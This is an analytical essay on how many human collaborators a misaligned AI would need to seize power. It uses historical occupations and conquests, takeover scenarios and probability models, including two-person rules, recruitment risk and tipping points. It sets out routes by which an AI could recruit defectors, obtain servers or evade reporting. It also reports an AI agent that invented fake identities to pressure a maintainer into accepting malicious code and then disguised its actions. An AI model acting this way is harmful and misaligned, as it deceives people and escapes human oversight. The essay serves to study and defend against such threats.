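Bribing one member of a movement to block unity might help an AI win, but the AI would then have to govern billions of people. Some human conquerors have won and then governed with very few people of their own. Local people did most of the work for the Germans who ran occupied France and for the Spaniards who attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The French and the Mexicans had different reasons for helping, and counterforces such as stigma and punishment would affect some of those reasons much more than others.

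### Supervising a country

From June 1940 the German army administered about three-fifths of France. Arne Radtke-Delacor's *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich* puts its initial administrative staff at about 1,500 officials for more than 20 million people. By the summer of 1944 Germany occupied the whole country, but transfers to the east had cut the staff to 1,180, or about one for every 33,000 people. In Denmark, according to a German memorandum of 1941, 89 officials were enough for 3.8 million people.

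The Germans called this method *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration. Its main theorist was Werner Best, an SS lawyer who ran the administrative section in Paris until 1942. His maxim was to achieve every necessary aim with the least possible supervision. French ministries and local offices kept working, and the armistice obliged the French government to tell all its officials to follow German instructions. German officials set the aims and checked the results, and French officials did the work. This required fewer German staff, and the Germans hoped that people would accept an order more readily from a French office.

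The light supervision was not evidence of mild intentions. Radtke-Delacor writes that Best saw France as a trial run for governing a German-dominated Europe. In 1942 Best wrote that destroying or driving out a foreign people did not violate the "laws of life" if done completely.

| Group in France | Approximate number | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| German administrative officials, summer 1944 | 1,180 | 0.003% |
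| German police, 1942 | 7,400 | 0.02% |
| French police | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| French people who ever joined a collaborationist party or force | 150,000–250,000 | 0.4–0.6% |
| French civilian officials | 500,000–1,000,000 | 1.3–2.5% |

The police figures come from *General Introduction Part II*, a comparison of France, Belgium and the Netherlands by EHRI, a network of Holocaust archives. The last two rows are rough ranges, because the parties exaggerated their membership and some counts of officials include groups such as teachers while others don't.

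The number of German police also depends on whom one counts. Chemins de mémoire's *The services of German repression in Occupied France* gives about 21,000 people employed to keep order in March 1942, a figure that probably includes the soldiers who guarded railways and camps. Even by that count, French police outnumbered German police almost five to one.

These figures show how few people Germany needed to administer France, but it first needed a huge army to defeat France. It also kept hundreds of thousands of other soldiers there for most of the occupation, and French officials who thought of ignoring an order knew those soldiers were there.

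### When compliers refused

The arrests of Jews in France in 1942 show how much compliers will do and where they may stop. As EHRI recounts, the SS commander Karl Oberg offered the French police more independence if they helped with the deportations. The French government agreed in July, but only for Jews who were foreign or stateless. French police carried out the mass arrests in Paris that month, using lists that French offices had drawn up. In August the French authorities handed over more than 10,000 people from the part of the country that Germany had not yet occupied.

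Church leaders then protested, and the United States put pressure on the Vichy government. In early September Pierre Laval, its head, refused to continue the mass arrests. The German police could not use any of the thirty trains they had available for October, because they had too few men of their own and needed French help against the Resistance.

About a quarter of the 320,000 Jews in France died, compared with about three-quarters of the 140,000 in the Netherlands. There the SS had taken direct control of the police, and the Dutch authorities did not protest when the deportations began. Laval's refusal can explain only part of the gap, because the two countries differed in other ways too. For example, Dutch Jews had fewer organised ways to hide in 1942.

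Believers, who helped because they wanted the occupier to win, became more useful when compliers refused. In the autumn of 1942 the regular Dutch police grew reluctant to arrest Jews in their homes, so the Germans replaced them with special units of Dutch National Socialists. Yad Vashem's *French Police* describes a similar change in France, where the Germans and the French fascist militia took over after the police eventually stopped arresting Jews. A regime with few believers can collect taxes and run the trains, but it may have trouble carrying out orders that ordinary officials find intolerable.

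A misaligned AI might have less trouble with reluctant officials. It could run thousands of copies of itself and assign one to every clerk, so it would soon notice if files kept going missing. Laval could refuse partly because Oberg was short of men, but an AI would need people only for physical work such as making arrests. Compliers would keep some power over it until it had robots that could replace them.

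Some of the French did more than comply. The Vichy government passed its first anti-Jewish law in October 1940 as part of its own programme, and it was as eager as the Germans to crush the Communist Party. Its leaders were partly using the occupation to defeat their political opponents in France.

### Who besieged Tenochtitlan

In Mexico, local quarrels were the main reason people helped the invaders. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that less than 1% of the attackers at the siege of Tenochtitlán were Spaniards. About 1,000 Spaniards were there when the city surrendered on 13 August 1521. The popular story that Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire by themselves leaves out their local allies.

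Estimates of the allied army range from about 50,000 to 200,000. A Kirkus review of one of Restall's books reports his estimate of 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard, which fits the top of that range. He also estimates that the combined force was four or five times as large as the enemy's.

The best-known allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never absorbed. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards on their arrival in September 1519, but then joined them and supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to.

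The Spaniards needed that safe place in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. Spanish accounts say that Aztec envoys then asked the Tlaxcalans to join them against the Spaniards. A Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, favoured the alliance, but other leaders refused. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed the remaining Spanish force that summer, but they had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and had known the Spaniards for less than a year.

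Later generations of Mexicans called the Tlaxcalans traitors, which Carballo considers a myth. The inhabitants of central Mexico were loyal to their own city-states, so the Tlaxcalans had no shared people to betray. They spoke the same language as the Aztecs, Nahuatl, but the idea that both were "Indians" came from Europe.

Restall writes that the attackers were mainly subjects of the Aztec empire, and that some came from the three cities that had ruled it. One of the three, Texcoco, provided the base on the lake from which the Spaniards launched their ships. According to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the Spaniards could not have brought those ships into the battle without Texcoco's cooperation.

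These allies were quick to leave when the siege went badly. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies went home. They came back in July, when the defenders had retreated to one district of the city. Their estimate of *p*, the chance of victory in the rule for one person's choice, had fallen and then risen again.

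### Conquistadors as a precedent for AI

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. He was replying to people who thought that an AI would start in a laboratory with almost no resources and would therefore need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

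Kokotajlo thinks Cortés is a counterexample, along with Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their technology was better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. The Spaniards fought mostly with swords, their guns were slow to reload, and many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth.

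He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey him. The conqueror has to defeat rivals in battle, but he can begin with a small one. Each victory wins him allies for the next battle, including some of the people he has just beaten. He also has to offer a better Schelling point (a choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to) than other would-be rulers do. On this view, an AI could start small and grow the same way, without inventing miracle weapons.

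Some of Kokotajlo's readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish force and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also argued that an epidemic could not have cut an empire's strength by more than about 90%, so a force that beat an empire 10,000 times its size would still have beaten the equivalent of a healthy one 1,000 times its size. But a society that loses most of its people may lose much more than 90% of its strength, because the survivors can no longer organise themselves.

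I think the objection is right about the empire's weakness but doesn't explain the alliances. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés in 1519, before the smallpox epidemic. The disease then killed many of them, including Maxixcatzin, a ruler who had supported the alliance, but the Tlaxcalans kept fighting for the Spaniards.

Another objection is that the conquest was much slower than it sounds. Restall points out that the Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico when Tenochtitlan fell, and the wars in and around the former empire lasted another 26 years. Spaniards were a minority on their own side in those wars too. In a discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter added that the Spaniards at first left local rulers and tribute systems in place, and took much longer to establish direct control.

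If an AI takeover were this slow, people would have years to change their minds about helping it, but they might not. The Tlaxcalans also had years to reconsider, and they kept fighting for Spain, as far away as Central America.

Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. In his main example, most of Cortés's force were allies from inside the empire, so he did not defeat an empire thousands of times the size of his force. The case is good evidence that outsiders with a modest advantage can end up ruling a region that is already divided, but much weaker evidence that they could take over a united one.

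### What each kind of helper would respond to

Part of the difference between France and Mexico is timing. The German army had already defeated France and could take over a working state, so it needed few believers and many compliers. Cortés was still fighting, so he needed allies who would risk their lives. Once his side had won, the Spaniards relied on compliers too.

Stigma and punishment affect open believers most, because they are easy to identify and few enough for their neighbours to shun.

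Compliers are much harder to shame, because nearly everyone around them is doing the same thing and wants the water supply to keep working. Punishment also has little effect on them. Suppose an official's job is worth 30 to her, she faces no stigma for keeping it, and she has a 5% chance of a penalty of 200 if humans win. Under the rule, she keeps the job if she thinks the AI has more than a 25% chance of winning. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 40%, but after a takeover she would probably put the AI's chance near 100%.

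Instructions given in advance might influence compliers more. The Dutch and Belgian governments had ordered their top civil servants to stay in their posts and cooperate with the occupier. Many also stayed because they feared that local fascists would replace them. A government could instead tell its officials beforehand which orders to refuse, such as an order to hand over a population register. Nobody knows how many would follow these instructions, but an official who refused would at least know that her colleagues had received the same ones.

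Stigma and the courts would do little to stop allies of convenience, who help the AI because they share an enemy with it and who have their own side's approval. In Tlaxcala, the danger was in refusing to help. Xicotencatl the Younger left the campaign against the Aztecs in 1521, and Cortés had him hanged. If the Spanish accounts are right, other Tlaxcalan leaders agreed to the hanging.

Such allies might still hold back if they doubted what they would get. Carballo explains that powerful states in central Mexico taxed the places they conquered but mostly left them to govern themselves, and that the Tlaxcalans expected something similar from Spain. But Spain was starting to build a much more controlling empire. The Tlaxcalans kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but they had to campaign for it. A Tlaxcalan history presented to the Spanish king left out the battles of 1519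 and showed local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys. Spain also still needed Tlaxcalan soldiers, whereas an AI might soon have no use for its human allies.

The surest way to keep a rival from allying with an AI would be to settle the quarrel that makes the alliance attractive. The Aztecs tried to settle theirs with the Tlaxcalans in 1520, but the Tlaxcalans had already allied with the Spanish.

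## How many defectors would be enough

Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies, but an AI might need far fewer because it could do most of the work itself. A handful of defectors could change the outcome only if the AI were too weak to win alone but strong enough to win with their help.

Suppose, using an invented number, that help from a few well-placed people multiplies the AI's odds of winning by four. That help would raise its chance of winning much more if the chance were already near 50% than if it were close to 0% or 100%.

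| AI's chance of winning alone | Chance with the defectors' help | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 99% | 99.7% | less than 1 |

Defectors are probably most useful to an AI that has little time to act. An AI that was growing stronger every month could wait until it needed nobody, and telling a human about its plans in the meantime would be a needless risk. It would have more reason to recruit early if it expected its developers to replace it soon, or a rival AI to act first.

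### Winning without human allies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems no cleverer than humans could overpower humanity if they worked together. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year. By comparison, the world has about 5 billion people of working age. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

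Humans could still switch the computers off, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run safe from shutdown. They might get one through human allies, whom they could deceive, threaten or win over with sincere promises of better treatment. But he doesn't think allies are essential, because the AIs might also secretly use a company's own servers while seeming to do their jobs, or control enough military equipment to defend a site. He also notes that renting server time doesn't require appearing in person, so an AI could pose as a customer or make the contract itself.

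They play a larger part in his second scenario, in which people have been cautious and run only a few AIs. A single AI might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit a few people to rent more and more computing power for it. The woman with the hosting company could matter a great deal here, because she would be helping while the AI was still weak.

Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs would cooperate with one another against humans, because he wants to know what would happen if they did. But if half of them stayed loyal to humans, the defenders would have millions of tireless workers too. The two sides might then be close enough in strength for a few human defectors to matter.

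The AIs would also need someone to repair power lines and replace broken chips. Karnofsky expects AIs to control many robots by the time they are that numerous. An AI that acted earlier would need people to do this work, but they could be compliers, or contractors who did not know who they were working for.

His estimate of the number of copies is rough, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would still be about three million of them, more than any company employs.

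### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group of humans could use AI to take over a country. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. Even the German occupiers of France depended on French police, who sometimes refused. If AI systems could do these jobs, the plotters would no longer need anyone else's agreement. Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about AI systems that are loyal to a leader rather than to the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and cases where only a few people can use the most capable systems.

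The same change would reduce the number of people a misaligned AI needs. Suppose 12,000 people in a country are willing to help one, and stigma and fear of punishment cut this number to 6,000. That would stop an AI that needs 10,000 soldiers, but it may make no difference to one that needs three people.

A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human who attempted such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The coup leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use other people to control it. He could do as much damage as a defector, and species solidarity would not hold him back, because he would think the AI was working for him.

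The comparison between a human coup and an AI takeover has limits. A president who sends troops into the capital has legal authority, and many soldiers would obey out of habit. An AI has no such authority, so it might gain more from one defector in high office than from thousands of ordinary ones. Davidson and colleagues think that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers once provided. This is a sensible defence against human plotters but a weaker one against a misaligned AI, whose training has by definition already gone wrong.

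### Tasks that one person can ruin

The benefit of having fewer defectors depends on the kind of task. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds. A weakest-link task fails if any one person fails. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. In a summed task, such as collecting money, only the total matters. In a best-shot task, only the best single effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and one hit is enough.

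Keeping an AI contained could easily be a weakest-link task. Suppose 1,000 people could each release it alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of defecting, independently of the others. The chance of at least one defector is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, the same as the chance of a veto in the 1,000-person movement under Park and Tegmark's unanimity rule. If a counterforce halves each person's chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defector is still 39%.

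| Each person's chance of defecting | Average number of defectors among 1,000 | Chance of at least one | Chance that both people in at least one of 500 pairs defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 39% | 0.0125% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.0005% |

If each person had a 1% chance of defecting, halving that chance would make almost no difference, because at least one person would still almost certainly defect. Each person's chance would have to be about one in 100,000 to bring the chance of any defection down to 1%.

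Counterforces are more effective against summed tasks. If the AI needs people to earn money or do physical work for it, half as many defectors will contribute about half as much, as the second column suggests. The outcome still depends on how much the AI can do by itself. An AI that needs the work of ten people will fail if it loses half of its twelve defectors, but if it loses half of forty, it will still have twice as many as it needs.

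The 0.1% in this example is invented, and the record of espionage suggests it may be too high for vetted employees. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015. Several million Americans typically hold security clearances, so this is roughly one known spy per million cleared people a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would spy within ten years is about 1%.

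However, this figure leaves out spies who were never caught. It also comes from people who mostly had no reason to think the Soviet Union was about to conquer the United States, so their *p* in the rule for one person's choice was close to zero. Someone who expected an AI to win within the year would face a very different choice.

### Requiring two people

An organisation can redesign a weakest-link task instead of trying to change its staff. If it divides the 1,000 people into 500 pairs and lets nobody act without their partner, the AI needs both members of a pair to defect. If each person has a 0.1% chance of defecting, the chance that both members of a given pair defect is one in a million. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 500 pairs is about 0.05%, more than a thousand times lower than 63%. Halving each person's chance of defecting also divides this risk by four, so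 stigma and punishment are more effective when nobody can act alone.

These figures are correct only if the partners choose independently, and they often won't. They may be friends or share a grudge against their employer, and a defector could try to persuade her partner. If a defector's partner has a 10% chance of defecting too, the chance that at least one pair defects is 4.9%, about a hundred times higher than before.

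A public event could also raise everyone's chance of defecting at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an incident that makes the AI look unbeatable. If it happens, each person has a 1% chance of defecting, and otherwise nobody defects. Each person's average chance is still 0.1%. Where one person is enough, the risk falls from 63% to 10%, because there are no defections unless the incident happens. Where the AI needs a pair, the risk rises from 0.05% to about 0.5%. Requiring two people still reduces the risk by a factor of about 20, compared with about 1,000 when people decide independently.

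Working in pairs is also slower, so a manager in an emergency may be tempted to let one person act alone. An AI could presumably help create such an emergency.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get past one of these human checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

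In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several online identities to pressure one of them. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

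AISI found no evidence of real harm but said that several attempts had only narrowly failed. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded by warning about approvals that depend on one person's judgement.

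The maintainer was the target of a deception, so the refusal is evidence of caution rather than loyalty to humans. The case is still relevant because it shows that an AI can find the person whose approval it needs and try to influence them without being told to. A second reviewer would help against a bribe but might help less against a lie, since the same story could fool both.

The circumstances were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could not finish the task without going beyond its limits. AISI could not tell whether the agent always knew it was dealing with real people. The agent was trying to finish a test, and nothing suggests it wanted power. But AISI had never seen a model aim this kind of manipulation at real people.

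### The risk of asking

Every person an AI recruits can expose it. If each recruit has a 5% chance of revealing the plan, the probability that 20 recruits all keep it secret is 0.95^20, or 36%. With five recruits the probability is 77%, and with 50 it is 8%. Because a single defector can reveal the plan, a small change in each person's behaviour has a large effect. If an amnesty or a guilty conscience raises each recruit's chance of revealing the plan from 5% to 10%, the probability that all 20 keep it secret falls from 36% to 12%.

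Five per cent may be too high. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated how often insiders talk, using three secrets that eventually came out, including the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest estimate was a chance of about four in a million per person per year. But most of those insiders worked for institutions they trusted and would have lost their jobs for talking. A person who has just agreed to help an AI overthrow humanity may be much less comfortable keeping the secret.

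The AI also has to find its recruits, and people who refuse are more likely to report it than people who accept. Suppose that out of every 100 people it approaches, 10 agree and 30 of the other 90 go to the police. The AI would then have a one-in-four chance of getting its first recruit before anyone reports it, and a one-in-sixteen chance of getting two.

If an AI approached people at random and only one in a thousand was willing to help, its chance of recruiting anyone before someone reported it would be about 0.3%. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 trusted employees is willing, but this is much less useful to the AI if it doesn't know who that person is. Stigma makes willing people harder to identify and gives everyone else more reason to report an approach.

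The AI's odds improve if it can tell who sympathises with it. An AI that had read people's private conversations with chatbots might choose so well that half of those it approached agreed. If a third of the rest still reported it, it would have a 75% chance of getting a first recruit before anyone reported it. Some defectors might also volunteer, so the AI would not have to risk approaching them. And a report does not always end a plan, since the police may not believe it or may act too slowly.

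The limit on recruiting therefore protects best against an AI that needs many people, and less well against an AI that needs only one or two and can choose them carefully.

### A tipping point of 25%

Two well-known percentages might seem to show how many defectors would be enough. The first comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, in which Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, everyone was paired with somebody in their group, and both named a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

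The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a new name. In the five groups where this minority made up 21% or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of equal-sized groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the one that failed.

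Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. In their mathematical model, the tipping point is lower when people take fewer past encounters into account. Earlier theories had proposed figures from 10% to 40%. Participants in the experiment also had no reason to care which name won, whereas most people would care a great deal whether an AI took over.

The experiment is more relevant to stigma than to takeover. A minority of committed sympathisers might make it normal to say that an AI should rule. In the invented town, only 10% privately favoured this, well below 25%, but an AI could add false accounts to reach that share. If the town's 1,000 people talked in an online forum, 200 false accounts and the 100 sympathisers would together make up 25% of the 1,200 apparent participants. Centola and colleagues point to the Chinese government's use of people who pose as ordinary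 users to influence online discussion.

This threshold might matter to an AI that wanted people to accept its rule. But an AI that needed only a single password could succeed even if 99.9% of people were openly hostile to it.

### The 3.5% rule

The second figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that no government had survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a peak event against it, such as a mass demonstration. According to the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, the data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. In the United States today, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people.

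Chenoweth later cautioned, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), that the figure summarises past movements and does not guarantee success for future ones. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and one in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as numbers. As the Commons Library notes, nobody knows whether the rule will hold now that campaigners deliberately aim for it, and the success rate of mass movements has fallen in recent years.

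The 3.5% figure refers to people who protest openly, and their numbers matter partly because they are visible. If 3.5% of a population is marching, many more people probably sympathise. Defectors would mostly work in secret, and three of them in the right posts could matter more than a million marchers. The figure is also an estimate of what it takes to remove a government, so it applies more naturally to people resisting an AI that had already taken power.

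It probably wouldn't transfer well to that case either. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, successful movements win over some of the regime's own supporters. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and officials may stop carrying out orders when they think the government is about to fall. A large protest might persuade an AI's human police and clerks to stop work, but an AI that had replaced them with machines could ignore a protest of any size.
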